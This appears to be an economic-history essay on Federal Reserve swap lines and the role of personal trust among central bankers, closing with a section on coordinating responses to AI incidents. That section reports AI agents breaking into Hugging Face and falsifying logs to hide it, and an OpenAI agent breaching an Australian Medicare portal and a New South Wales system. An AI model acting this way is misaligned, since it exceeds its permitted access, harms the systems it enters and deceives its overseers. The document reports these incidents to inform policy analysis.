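Sahasrabuddhe also tests the role of personal ties by comparing two Bank of England governors from the same decade. Cromer had worked in Washington and got on well with Martin. In November 1964 he and Coombs raised $3 billion for the pound from eleven central banks, largely by calling people they knew. Leslie O'Brien replaced Cromer in July 1966 and couldn't do the same. In November 1967 European central bankers told O'Brien to go to the IMF, and the British government devalued the pound from $2.80 to $2.40.

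This comes close to an ideal comparison, with the same country and currency but a different governor. But the lenders had lost patience before Cromer left. At an acrimonious meeting in Basel in September 1965, France withdrew from a new rescue and others reduced their shares, despite Cromer's friendships. By 1967 the lenders had been asked to save the same exchange rate several times and could reasonably doubt that another loan would be enough. The Fed, however, raised its limit for O'Brien and lent him almost as much in 1967 as it had lent Cromer in 1965.

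Friendship may even have done harm. Coombs let the Bank of England renew its three-month swaps so freely that in January 1966 James Callaghan, the finance minister, apparently assumed they could run beyond six months. From 1964 to 1969 these short-term debts were worth over 40% of Britain's reserves. Naef thinks such easy credit let governments put off decisions about taxes and spending.

### Swaps for banks short of dollars

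McCauley and Schenk (2020), in *Central bank swaps then and now*, found in the archives that the Fed used its swap lines in the 1960s partly to help banks that were short of dollars. Most accounts treat those swaps as a tool for defending exchange rates and the swaps of 2007 as something new.

By the 1960s banks in Europe were taking deposits and making loans in dollars, known as eurodollars. At the end of a quarter or a year, many banks pulled their money out of this market, much as they did in 2008, and eurodollar interest rates jumped. The BIS then drew dollars from the Fed and deposited them with commercial banks, bearing the risk that one might fail. After the pound's devaluation in 1967, the BIS drew $346 million for such deposits.

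Except for the size, this is very close to what the ECB did in December 2007, including the aim of getting banks past the new year. The Fed's motive was similar too. McCauley and Schenk write that the Fed wanted to stop trouble in the eurodollar market from interfering with its policy at home. The BIS acted here as a bank with an account at the Fed, and its dinners played little part in the arrangement.

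These operations seem to have been largely forgotten by 2007. They were short-lived, and the people who had run them had long since retired. When William Poole worried in December 2007 that traders would mistake a swap line for currency intervention, he was thinking of the better-known use of the 1960s lines. Patricia Mosser recalled that the Fed had no tested tool for getting dollars to foreign banks. The Fed had let most of the old lines lapse in 1998 and kept only those for Canada and Mexico.

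### Two days in September 2001

The attacks of 11 September 2001 damaged offices and communications in lower Manhattan, so banks had difficulty making and receiving dollar payments. Foreign banks expecting dollars from New York didn't get them on time.

On 13 September 2001 the Fed and the ECB announced a swap line of $50 billion. By the next day the Bank of England had one of $30 billion, and the Fed had raised Canada's standing line from $2 billion to $10 billion. The three lines totalled $90 billion, almost four times the combined size of the first lines of December 2007. All three arrangements were to last thirty days.

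Mervyn King, then a deputy governor, says he arranged the British line with Roger Ferguson, the Fed's vice chairman, with whom he was on close terms. Alan Greenspan, the chairman, was flying home from a meeting of central bankers in Switzerland when the attacks began, and his plane turned back, so Ferguson was in charge in Washington. It must have helped King that he already knew him. Like Coombs and Koszul, both were officials just below the top.

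The ECB's line is harder to attribute to friendship. No one has described a tie between Ferguson and anyone in Frankfurt comparable to his tie with King, yet the ECB got a larger line than the Bank of England and got it sooner. The ECB was only three years old and had never had a swap line with the Fed. But its president, Wim Duisenberg, had been going to Basel for years and was no stranger to the Fed.

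The nature of the emergency probably mattered more. The banks were clearly not to blame for their shortage of dollars, so a central bank could ask for help without casting doubt on them, and there was no need to argue about whether lending would reward recklessness. Both concerns complicated the 2007 talks.

### How much did precedent explain?

By 2007 the Fed therefore had a settled legal basis for swap lines, a way of recording them in its accounts and a recent agreement with the ECB that had worked. It also had staff who had been there in 2001, including Karen Johnson, who headed its international finance staff that year and presented the swap proposal to the FOMC in September 2007. These precedents and this experience may be the strongest rival to the argument about personal trust, because they explain how central bankers could agree on large sums quickly without designing a new arrangement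 or relying on anyone's assurances about how it would work.

Membership in the old network also predicts fairly well who got a line. Besides the Bank of England and the BIS, Naef lists the central banks of thirteen countries as members: Austria, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Mexico, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland. In 2008 all of these countries could get dollars from the Fed, through their own lines or the ECB's. Newcomers received only one of the first nine lines opened in 2007 and 2008 (Australia's), but four of the last five (all except Mexico's). None of the seven countries that *Bankers' Trust* lists as refused had belonged to the old network.

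The central banks of Norway and Denmark had been swap partners of the Fed decades before 2008, which helps explain why they got lines without special conditions even though their governors were outside the inner circle. But the Fed had chosen its partners in the 1960s largely because they were rich countries with important currencies. They were still rich when the crisis came, so wealth could explain why the Fed chose them both times.

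Precedent explains the timing less well, because it makes agreement easier only once both sides want to agree. In September 2007 the Fed and the ECB had a ready contract and experienced staff, but they took eleven weeks longer than the two days they had needed in 2001, because the ECB didn't want a line by itself. In 1931, too, Harrison had Strong's 1925 credit as a model, but it did nothing to persuade the French government.

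An official who proposed a swap line in 2007 also faced old objections. In *The Evolution of the Federal Reserve Swap Lines Since 1962*, Bordo, Humpage and Schwartz record fears that the lines allowed the Fed to get around Congress, which is supposed to approve public spending. They also find that swaps can calm a crisis both by adding to a country's reserves and by showing that central banks are working together.

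Personal ties and precedent partly overlap as explanations, because friends created some of the precedents. Strong and Norman arranged the transactions that gave Coombs his legal basis, and Koszul worked out the basic swap in his apartment. Acquaintance seems to have mattered most when an arrangement was new and two people had to try it before their institutions were convinced. After that, others could use it without knowing its inventors or each other. South Korea and Singapore had never belonged to the old network, but in October 2008 the Fed could offer them a contract it had already used with nine other central banks.

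## After 2008: the same lines with different people

Central banks have relied on the swap lines since 2008 in a European debt crisis, a pandemic and a panic over American and Swiss banks. By the end of 2013 Trichet, King and Shirakawa had retired, and Bernanke had a month left as chairman of the Fed. If the lines depended on these four men's confidence in one another, their successors should have found them harder to open and use. All four were still in office when the European debt crisis came to a head in May 2010, but the swap agreements had expired.

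### Ten hours in May 2010

The Fed let its temporary swap lines expire on 1 February 2010, and according to its minutes no strain appeared in the markets. Within weeks, investors began to doubt that Greece and some other euro-area countries could pay their debts, and then that the banks holding those debts were safe. By May, banks in Europe had to pay very high rates for longer-term dollar loans, if they could get them at all.

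Trichet called Bernanke on Saturday 8 May 2010. The same day, the FOMC's secretariat sent members a memo, *Arrangements for a Videoconference on May 9, 2010* (Luecke 2010), calling them to a meeting at 11:15 the next morning. Bernanke told them that Trichet had made "what I would characterize as a personal appeal" to reopen the lines, and that King and Shirakawa had called that morning with the same request. Sahasrabuddhe, who quotes the transcript in her working paper, adds that Trichet had told Bernanke in strict confidence about "very significant decisions" at the ECB.

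Bernanke repeated the phrase "personal appeal" later in the call, so he evidently thought it would carry weight with his colleagues. But such an appeal can't have been a requirement. King and Shirakawa phoned after Bernanke had already called the meeting. The central banks of Switzerland and Canada also got lines that weekend, though *United States*, a Yale case study of the reopened lines from the New Bagehot Project, names only the ECB, the Bank of England and the Bank of Japan as having asked for them directly.

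The members had to answer Poole's question again, because the ECB and the euro area's national central banks held just over $150 billion in reserves of their own. Bernanke repeated his 2007 answer that both sides preferred to keep those reserves separate, and added that a swap would give investors confidence and symbolise cooperation. William Dudley, who had succeeded Geithner at the New York Fed, argued for unlimited lines because a fixed sum might lead banks to borrow early for fear that it would run out.

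According to the Federal Reserve's minutes, the members also set conditions. They wanted fewer partners than in 2008 and proper consultation with the US government. They wanted the Fed to publish the contracts and, every week, how much each central bank had drawn. When a congressman asked Bernanke at a 2009 hearing which foreign banks got the Fed's dollars, he had answered, "I don't know." Above all, the members insisted that the lines depend on "strong and effective actions" by the European authorities to repair public finances and support markets. The ECB had set a condition of its own in December 2007, when it made its participation depend on what the Fed did at home, but the Fed's condition involved budgets that Trichet didn't control.

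The vote was unanimous, but it only authorised Bernanke to agree to the lines. European governments were still working on their rescue package, so the members relied on what he had learned in private about its contents. Personal trust was probably most useful here, because Trichet had to share a secret that could have moved markets, and Bernanke had to judge whether Europe would do what Trichet said it would.

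The Federal Reserve announced four of the lines at 9:15 that evening, ten hours after the meeting was due to begin, and announced Japan's line the next day. The ECB drew on its line on Tuesday 11 May. In 2007 the Federal Reserve and the ECB had taken eleven weeks to get from a plan to a vote.

The governors were also gathering in Basel. Luecke's memo mentions arrangements for participants at the BIS, and ForexLive reported from there on the Monday that Trichet was chairing the Global Economy Meeting. No other swap decision since 2007 is known to have fallen so close to a meeting at the BIS. But the three governors appealed to Bernanke by telephone, and Greece's troubles would have forced a decision that weekend wherever the governors had been.

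American interests were clear. The Irish Times' *Cantillon* reports from the transcripts that the committee heard US banks had $24 billion at stake in Greece and Portugal and $208 billion in Spain, Ireland and Italy. Narayana Kocherlakota of the Minneapolis Fed said in a speech covered by the reporter Steven Beckner that the Fed had not acted out of "any special love for Europe". The New York Fed's *Letter to the Editor Regarding Central Bank Liquidity Swaps* (2012) likewise said that the lines were there to shield American markets and borrowers from Europe's troubles. The figures support this explanation, though officials would be expected to give it to an American audience.

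Japan is the best evidence in this episode that friendship mattered. Shirakawa told Sahasrabuddhe that the crisis had not reached Japan, that the Fed saw no need for a line, and that his closeness to Bernanke made the request much simpler. But the Fed had treated the Bank of Japan as one of its largest partners since September 2008, when Shirakawa was new as governor.

The Fed left nine of its 2008 swap lines closed, including those with Mexico, Australia and Norway. Mexico's well-connected central bank governor, Guillermo Ortiz, had left office a few months earlier. Because the Fed also left out eight other countries, Mexico's exclusion is weak evidence that his departure mattered. FOMC members discussed Mexico briefly and decided to explain its absence only if somebody asked.

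### Sheets's worry, and the price cut of 2011

Some Fed officials had wanted to avoid having to rebuild the swap lines from nothing. At an FOMC meeting in 2009, Nathan Sheets said that if the world blew up in eight or ten years, the hard step would be going from "zero to four" lines, not from four to fourteen. He warned that "the folks in New York who did all the work" might have moved on by then.

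Sahasrabuddhe reads this as a fear of facing a crisis with new leaders, but Sheets's words better fit a worry about losing practical knowledge. The people in New York who did all the work were staff who wrote the contracts and carried out the draws, and they would take that knowledge with them, more than friendships. Some of it was diplomatic, though. In a later interview with Yale's oral history project, YPFS (2022), Sheets recalled a good deal of outreach to foreign central banks and finance ministries to explain what the Fed was doing and why.

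The reopening in May 2010 hardly tested his fear, because the lines had been closed for only three months, not ten years. A better test came in November 2011, when Mario Draghi replaced Trichet at the ECB. Four weeks later, the FOMC agreed to lend to the ECB more cheaply than it had under the reopened lines while Trichet was president.

On 28 November 2011 the committee halved the margin of one percentage point that it had charged since the reopening. On $10 billion borrowed for 84 days, the saving was

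$10 billion × 0.005 × 84/360 = about $12 million

The amount central banks owed the Fed rose from about $2 billion in October to close to $100 billion by December. It peaked at $109 billion on 15 February 2012, of which the ECB owed $90 billion. Borrowing rose partly because of the lower price and partly because dollars had become more expensive in the private market. For a year and a half the ECB had had an unlimited line and a president on excellent terms with Bernanke, but its banks had borrowed little through the line because the dollars cost too much.

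Bernanke also expected the lower rate to reduce the stigma of borrowing. But Beckner found considerable disagreement in the minutes, and the vote was nine to one. Lacker, who dissented, said he opposed a new provision allowing the Fed to borrow foreign currencies and relend them. He regarded such lending as fiscal policy and therefore the Treasury's responsibility.

Draghi's first month as ECB president suggests that the ECB's access to the swap lines had not depended on Trichet in particular. It doesn't show how an outsider would have fared, because Draghi had been governor of the Bank of Italy since 2006 and already knew the central bankers who met in Basel.

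### What a standing line puts in writing

On 31 October 2013, the Fed and the central banks of the euro area, Britain, Japan, Switzerland and Canada turned their temporary lines into standing lines. Any of the six could now obtain the currency of any other, though in practice they have wanted dollars. The $30 billion cap on Canada's line soon ended.

With a standing line, the central banks have already settled everything that Bernanke, Trichet and their staffs took until December 2007 to work out. When banks in Frankfurt run short of dollars, ECB officials tell the New York Fed how much they want and for how long. They take the exchange rate from the market and the interest rate from a formula.

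The swap contracts of May 2010 allowed draws of up to 88 days unless the parties agreed otherwise. If a central bank didn't repay on time, the New York Fed could renew the swap on its behalf at the same exchange rate and interest rate. The contracts therefore covered the case in which a lender would most need to trust a borrower. Governors didn't have to sign them. The head of markets signed for the Bank of England, and the general counsel signed for the Bank of Canada.

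The contract still doesn't oblige the Fed to lend. Under its 2010 rules, the FOMC had to approve any draw larger than $200 million or 15% of the line, whichever was greater, although the three-member subcommittee or the chairman could approve it if time was short. A standing line has no expiry date, but the FOMC votes every year on whether to keep it. The committee also sets the price, and the contracts contain no criteria for a sixth foreign central bank to qualify.

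Because the terms of a standing swap line are already agreed, a central bank that has one no longer needs a friend at the Federal Reserve to negotiate them, though it still needs the FOMC to support the arrangement.

### March 2020

In March 2020, as governments closed borders to slow Covid-19, companies and investors around the world all tried to raise cash at the same time, much of it in dollars. Jerome Powell had been Fed chair for two years and Christine Lagarde president of the ECB for four months. Sahasrabuddhe quotes a journalist who said Powell's foreign relationships were not "battle tested—yet".

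On Sunday 15 March the six central banks cut the margin on dollar loans to a quarter of a percentage point and added weekly loans of 84 days. Andrew Bailey became governor of the Bank of England the next morning. By Wednesday banks in the euro area had borrowed more than $100 billion through the ECB. On 20 March the central banks announced they would offer one-week loans daily instead of weekly. The amount outstanding reached about $450 billion in late May, second only to the peak of December 2008. The Bank of Japan owed roughly half of it.

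Nobody had to open a line for any of this, which makes it the clearest success of the standing contracts. Sahasrabuddhe herself calls it fortunate that the contracts existed. But the leaders already knew one another. Lagarde had run the IMF for eight years, Powell had sat on the FOMC since 2012, and Thomas Jordan of the Swiss National Bank had been on its governing board since 2007. As in September 2001, nobody could blame the banks for the emergency.

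The Fed also needed some new agreements. On 19 March it opened temporary lines for nine more central banks, the same nine it had left out in 2010:

| Central bank | Limit in October 2008 | Limit in March 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, Sweden | $30 billion each | $60 billion each |
| Brazil, Mexico, South Korea, Singapore | $30 billion each | $60 billion each |
| Denmark, Norway, New Zealand | $15 billion each | $30 billion each |

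In 2020 the Fed reused its 2008 list and doubled every limit. Eight of the nine central banks had a different governor by then; only Stefan Ingves in Sweden was governor both times. If personal ties had decided the choice in 2008, a new set of ties would have been unlikely to produce the same nine central banks, with limits in the same proportions.

If personal acquaintance did make the difference for one or two countries in 2008, as it may have for Mexico, then the Fed preserved that advantage by reusing the list, long after anyone remembered Ortiz's visits. Reusing the list also kept out the countries that had failed to get on it the first time.

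### India, Indonesia and Turkey in 2020

India again got no swap line, although its economy was by then larger than that of any emerging economy that got one. The Indian government reportedly sought one in the spring of 2020. As in 2008, the Reserve Bank of India lent dollars to local banks from its own reserves.

This weakens the idea that India missed out in 2008 because Duvvuri Subbarao was new and unknown. Shaktikanta Das, the governor when the Fed left India out again in 2020, was also a former civil servant, but he had been in office for more than a year. Raghuram Rajan, governor from 2013 to 2016, was a former chief economist of the IMF whom central bankers everywhere knew. India was also left out when the six central banks made their lines permanent in his second month, but it wasn't in a crisis then, so we can't tell what he might have obtained in one.

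India and others did get a way to borrow dollars from the Fed that they had lacked in 2008. On 31 March 2020 the Fed announced its FIMA repo facility, named after the "foreign and international monetary authorities" that can use it. A foreign central bank exchanges US government bonds it owns for dollars and buys the bonds back the next day with interest. It can then repeat the transaction. Eric Rosengren had proposed much the same in October 2008. The Fed made the facility permanent in 2021, with a limit of $60 billion for each borrower.

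The Fed has much less reason to care who runs the borrowing central bank when it holds American bonds instead of rupees. Indonesia, whose officials Geithner had told to put their house in order, announced within a week that it had access to the facility. But the facility only lets a country borrow dollars against American bonds it already owns, while a swap line provides dollars without requiring any dollar assets. Turkey had no swap line and had sold most of its American bonds by 2020, so the facility was of little use to it.

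### Sunday 19 March 2023

In March 2023, several American banks failed after depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and the panic spread to the Swiss bank Credit Suisse. On Sunday 19 March, the day UBS agreed to buy Credit Suisse, the six central banks announced that they would again offer one-week dollar loans daily, starting the next morning, which required only a change to the loan schedule.

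Three days later, central banks owed the Fed less than $1 billion through the swap lines and $60 billion through the FIMA facility, exactly the limit for one borrower. The Fed didn't name the borrower.

| Peak use | Fed | ECB | Bank of England | Bank of Japan | Owed through swap lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2008 | Bernanke | Trichet | King | Shirakawa | $583 billion |
| February 2012 | Bernanke | Draghi | King | Shirakawa | $109 billion |
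| May 2020 | Powell | Lagarde | Bailey | Kuroda | about $450 billion |
| March 2023 | Powell | Lagarde | Bailey | Kuroda | under $1 billion |

The amounts borrowed rise and fall with the need for dollars, and any effect of the change in central bankers is hard to find. The offer of daily loans in 2023 may have calmed banks that never took it up, so the small sum borrowed does not necessarily mean the loans were pointless.

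### Would Washington let the Fed lend?

In 2025 some European central bankers and supervisors began to worry that the Trump administration might use the swap lines as a weapon, a risk the contracts could not rule out. Reuters interviewed more than a dozen of them for a report carried by the Greek news site reporter.gr. Their concern was greatest in April, when new American tariffs shook the markets. Staff at several central banks were studying whether the banks could pool their dollar reserves.

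Early results were discouraging. Central banks outside the United States together own hundreds of billions of dollars, but only the Fed can create more. A pool of those dollars would also be least reliable in a general panic, when each central bank would find it hard to justify lending its dollars to others.

The Treasury, meanwhile, had used a swap line for political ends. In October 2025 it granted Argentina a $20 billion swap shortly before a legislative election that was very important to President Javier Milei, an ally of Trump. Trump said publicly that the United States would not be generous if Milei lost. The money came from a fund under the Treasury's control, so the FOMC had no vote. In 2008 the Fed had consulted the Treasury and the State Department about the four emerging economies, but no one suggested that a line should depend on who won an election.

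Other governments have since brought their requests to the Treasury. The May 2026 Reuters report *World awaits new Fed Chair's vision on independence* (Zawya) mentions Gulf and Asian countries seeking dollars after the war with Iran, and says South Korea's president reportedly raised the matter with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The United Arab Emirates' trade minister said his country wanted a swap line for prestige, since only five countries had one, and not as a rescue.

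The FIMA facility has come under the same pressure, even though it seemed to leave little to anyone's judgment. On 31 July 2026 the Treasury bought yen alongside Japan's finance ministry, the first joint purchase since 1998. Two days later Bessent called for raising the facility's $60 billion limit, and Japan then said it would use the facility to pay for further intervention. *The FIMA Cap and the Fed's Balance Sheet* (Money, Banking and Financial Markets, 2026) objects that a higher limit would let a foreign government temporarily decide the size of the Fed's balance sheet, at the Treasury's request.

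### The return of Kevin Warsh

In 2026 Kevin Warsh succeeded Powell as Fed chair. He had sat on the FOMC when it opened the swap lines in 2007 and 2008 and when it reopened five of them in 2010, and he was one of the few colleagues Bernanke tried out ideas on during the crisis. If experience and personal ties kept the lines safe, his appointment should have reassured foreign central bankers.

Warsh told the senators considering his appointment that the Fed's independence in setting interest rates did not fully extend to its other operations. When Senator Elizabeth Warren asked whether the Fed could disagree with the Treasury over swap lines, he replied in writing that Fed officials were not owed the same deference in international finance as in monetary policy, according to the Greek news site in.gr (2026). He also wants to shrink the Fed's balance sheet, which grows with every draw on a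 swap line. Campbell (2026), in *To shrink the balance sheet, Fed must move past 2019 fears*, calls this reduction a top priority of the new chair.

His position has respectable defenders. Lacker, who dissented in 2011, sees merit in a clearer division between monetary policy and the kind of lending he would leave to the Treasury, according to reporter.gr's account of a CNBC report. More than half a dozen policymakers told Reuters that they expected no large change for now, because the lines also protect American markets. At the FOMC's spring meeting, some participants suggested renewing the lines for longer than a year at a time, which would give borrowers a little more certainty.

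The European worries of 2025 had eased partly because Powell told an ECB conference that July that the Fed planned no change in how it supplied dollars. Central bankers had wanted to hear this from the chair even though the contracts had been in force the whole time. Written terms had replaced the appeals, the negotiations and much of the staff work that used to precede a loan, but they could not stop a later committee, or a president with influence over it, from deciding not to lend. On that point foreign central bankers were again relying on Powell's word, which could not bind his successor.

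European governors who know Warsh still cannot predict what the White House will ask of him. The ECB has been paying more attention to euros, which it can create itself. Its October 2026 speech, *Euro liquidity lines and the international monetary system* (2026), was about lending euros abroad. *ECB to review swap line framework over coming months* (Koroes, 2026) reports that in November the bank was preparing to review the terms of that lending. More euro lines might in time make the world less dependent on dollars, but they would not help a bank in Frankfurt that has to repay a dollar loan tomorrow.

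## What the case suggests for governments and laboratories in an AI crisis

An AI crisis could also force officials in several countries to agree within days while knowing little about what had gone wrong. It might begin with an AI agent, a program that uses an AI model to carry out a long task by itself, browsing websites and running code. In July 2026 nearly 700 agents built with models from the American company OpenAI broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel as fierce competition tests room*. If agents did the same to a Chinese power grid, Chinese officials would need to learn quickly that nobody in the US government had ordered it.

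In a 2023 article in Foreign Affairs, the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed a Geotechnology Stability Board modelled on the Financial Stability Board. The Financial Stability Board brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, and has its secretariat at the BIS in Basel. They argued that financial bodies try to contain risks to the whole system without stopping growth, and that AI, like finance, crosses borders too easily for any one government to manage.

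The proposal copies the part of the financial system that meets and agrees on standards, such as the Financial Stability Board. But governments created the Board only in 2009. The help in 2008 came from the Fed, under several conditions that may not hold for AI.

### What would take the place of dollars

In an AI crisis, a government or laboratory might need a report of what an AI agent had done, or access to a model so that its own experts could test it. It might need computing capacity, meaning time on the specialised chips that run AI models. Or it might want its rivals to pause work on their most capable models while it did the same.

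| | Who can supply it | What the supplier risks | Can the supplier take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars in 2008 | the Fed | a central bank that doesn't repay | yes, on a set date |
| Incident report | the company that ran the agent | penalties, lost customers, exposed secrets | no |
| Access to a model | its developer | leaks about how it works or how to misuse it | the access, but not what testers learned |
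| Computing capacity | owners of data centres | delays to their own work | yes, except for time already used |
| Mutual pause | all the leading developers together | falling behind a rival that cheats | yes, except for the time lost |

The Fed could create the dollars it lent, but whoever lends computing capacity has less left, as lenders of gold did in 1931. OpenAI was using about 7,000 chips to search some 50 petabytes of its own records for other incidents, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. A government that had to run a search that large in an emergency would need chips that somebody else was already using.

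Incident reports come closest to dollars in this respect. Often only the company that ran the agent has the full record of what it did, and sending a copy costs almost nothing. But the ECB could ask for dollars because it knew that its banks were short of them. The victim of a runaway agent may not know that anything has happened, so the company has to report the incident without being asked, even though it has the most reason to hesitate.

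By lending abroad, the Fed also protected American markets. A company that reports a breach gets a more doubtful benefit. It may prevent worse harm and keep governments' trust, but the embarrassment is immediate, and the breach might never have come out. A similar fear of stigma kept American banks away from the discount window. Governments have a clearer interest in reporting an accident when silence could lead to retaliation. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who points out that if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government could assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

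The swap lines were also reversible, and the Fed held the ECB's euros as security. A government that receives an incident report can offer no comparable security. If the report explains how the agent got in, the recipient could use the same method against someone else. The sender might also be passing off an attack as an accident.

Sahasrabuddhe's argument about personal trust may be stronger for AI than for the swap lines, where the Fed saw almost no credit risk in lending to the ECB. An official in Beijing who gets a call saying that an intrusion was accidental has much less evidence to rely on than the Fed did, so knowing whether the caller had been truthful before would help.

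### Who can act, and where they meet

The FOMC could open swap lines without asking Congress, and the Fed was lending its own dollars. In an AI crisis, an official contacted by a counterpart would usually need information that belongs to a private company. The company doesn't need a law to share it. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, a Czech report from November 2026 on Australia's response to a breach there, notes that companies still decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents. A government generally needs legislation to compel them, and Australia doesn't plan to introduce its bill until 2027.

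The Fed's partners in 2008 were mostly allies whose officials already met regularly. The closest equivalent for AI is a network of government institutes that study and test advanced models. It started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States as members. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members have tested models together, including agents, so their technical staff have had a chance to get to know one another. But the network can't order a company to hand over anything, and China was not a founding member.

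The companies have their own body, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This could help one laboratory warn another, but the forum doesn't include outside organizations that an agent may have broken into, such as a hospital or a foreign ministry.

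Some governments also deal directly with laboratories and, as with the swap lines, a few countries have better terms than the rest. The United States and Britain have arrangements to evaluate models before their release, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. In October 2026 Anthropic signed an agreement with Singapore on technical exchanges, testing standards and incident response, but the agreement gives Singapore no priority access to unreleased models.

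The Fed also had a contract it could reuse in 2008 and nine months of practice. Few governments have either for AI incidents, as Australia discovered in September 2026.

### Ninety-two days in Australia

On 18 June 2026, early on 19 June in Australia, an internal OpenAI agent without the safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and messages tabled in parliament, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files.

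OpenAI's review found no sign that the agent had seen patient records. AP's *OpenAI’s breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* reports that the portal held aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies, and that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called what the agent reached "not particularly sensitive". The delay therefore probably did little harm, but it would have been dangerous if the agent had damaged a hospital's systems or left itself a way back in.

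OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. It found the breach only because it was reviewing billions of past runs after the attack on Hugging Face. At 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later, just before a weekend. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's own AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

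| What was holding up the news | Dates in Australia | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had not found the breach | 19 June to 12 August | up to 54 |
| OpenAI knew but had not told Australia | 12 August to 10 September | at least 29 |
| Services Australia had the email, but senior officials had not heard | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

Better detection would have saved the most time. If OpenAI had noticed the breach on the day it happened and otherwise acted as it did, senior officials would have known after 38 days instead of 92. The government's own systems also missed the agent. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might never have come to light if the company had not written to the agency.

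A duty to notify could have shortened only the 38 days after OpenAI knew. If Australian law had required a report within three days of discovery, the email would have arrived by 15 August, 26 days sooner. A law that also named the right office might have saved most of the nine days that the news took to move up through the government. But a deadline that starts on discovery may, by itself, reward a company for not looking very hard.

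Any effect of personal acquaintance would have come within the same 38 days. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a machine-assisted compilation of other outlets' reports, states that Marles met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about a week before the company's email. If that is right, a senior minister met the head of the company when its security team had had the breach on file for weeks, and the meeting did not bring it to light. Altman may not have known about the breach, and the two men may not have known each other well.

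Contact between lower-level staff might have done more. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI's staff saw the breach as a technical matter and wanted to reach their technical counterparts. They ended up writing to a public inbox. A security engineer who knew someone at Services Australia or the AI Safety Institute could have phoned in August, said that something looked wrong and promised to call back with details. Such a call, like Tucker and Kohn's walk in South Africa, needs no formal proposal. Kwon said the company delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, but the engineer could have called before then.

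Australia was a founding member of the institutes' network, yet its AI Safety Institute was among the last to hear. Nobody seems to have thought of using the network to share such news. Evidently, people who work together on testing models don't use those contacts to send warnings unless they have agreed to.

OpenAI has since given some evidence of how quickly it can act. It told the hearing that it now monitors training runs as they happen and that an alarm goes off if a model uses the internet in ways it shouldn't. KBC reports that when another agent got into a New South Wales government system around the end of September, the company alerted the state within 48 hours. Australia still had no mandatory reporting rule for such incidents, so OpenAI didn't need one to report quickly. But it was in the middle of a national scandal and about to face a parliamentary committee, and it may not act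 as quickly without that pressure.

The company's promises were already unclear. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* quotes Kwon telling the committee on 6 October that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". Nine days later his colleague Chris Lehane told journalists in Singapore that OpenAI contacts those affected once it is "confident" that it has identified an incident, but he committed to no deadline. A company could follow Lehane's rule and still spend weeks becoming confident. Lehane had a fair point that some governments want a thorough analysis and others want to know at once, which is a reason for each government to write down what it wants.

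Australia has begun to do so. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the breach. On reporting, the review recommended only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), from the incident-tracking blog Bot Mutiny. HeadTopics reports that the length of the reporting period is still unclear and that companies that report on time can expect some protection from penalties.

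OpenAI and Anthropic both told the parliamentary committee that they would welcome mandatory reporting. They may have meant it, because a rule that applies to every company also reduces the stigma of reporting. A company that reports voluntarily stands out from competitors who stay silent. For a similar reason, the ECB took its swap line in 2007 only as part of a wider operation.

### The line between Washington and Beijing

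The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents and a separate dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The announcements match closely, except that the Americans write "super intelligence" where the Chinese write "AI", because President Trump dislikes the term "AI". Neither government explains in its announcement what counts as an incident.

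Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would still first need a domestic system requiring its large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other, and probably assign technical staff to the job. He thought an agent getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission would likely qualify. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the threshold to be higher, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

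The Australian breach would have met Triolo's test but not Chan's. A low threshold could also produce many messages. OpenAI alone has told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents. If officials in Beijing received notices every few days about agents probing obscure websites, they might stop reading them closely, just as Services Australia took a day and a half to open the email that mattered.

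On 10 November Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, described plans for exchanges on how to evaluate models before release and keep them under human control, along with the direct channel for serious incidents. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) points out that he didn't say whether the channel was working. A week later, the investor Stephen Wu was still asking who would staff each end.

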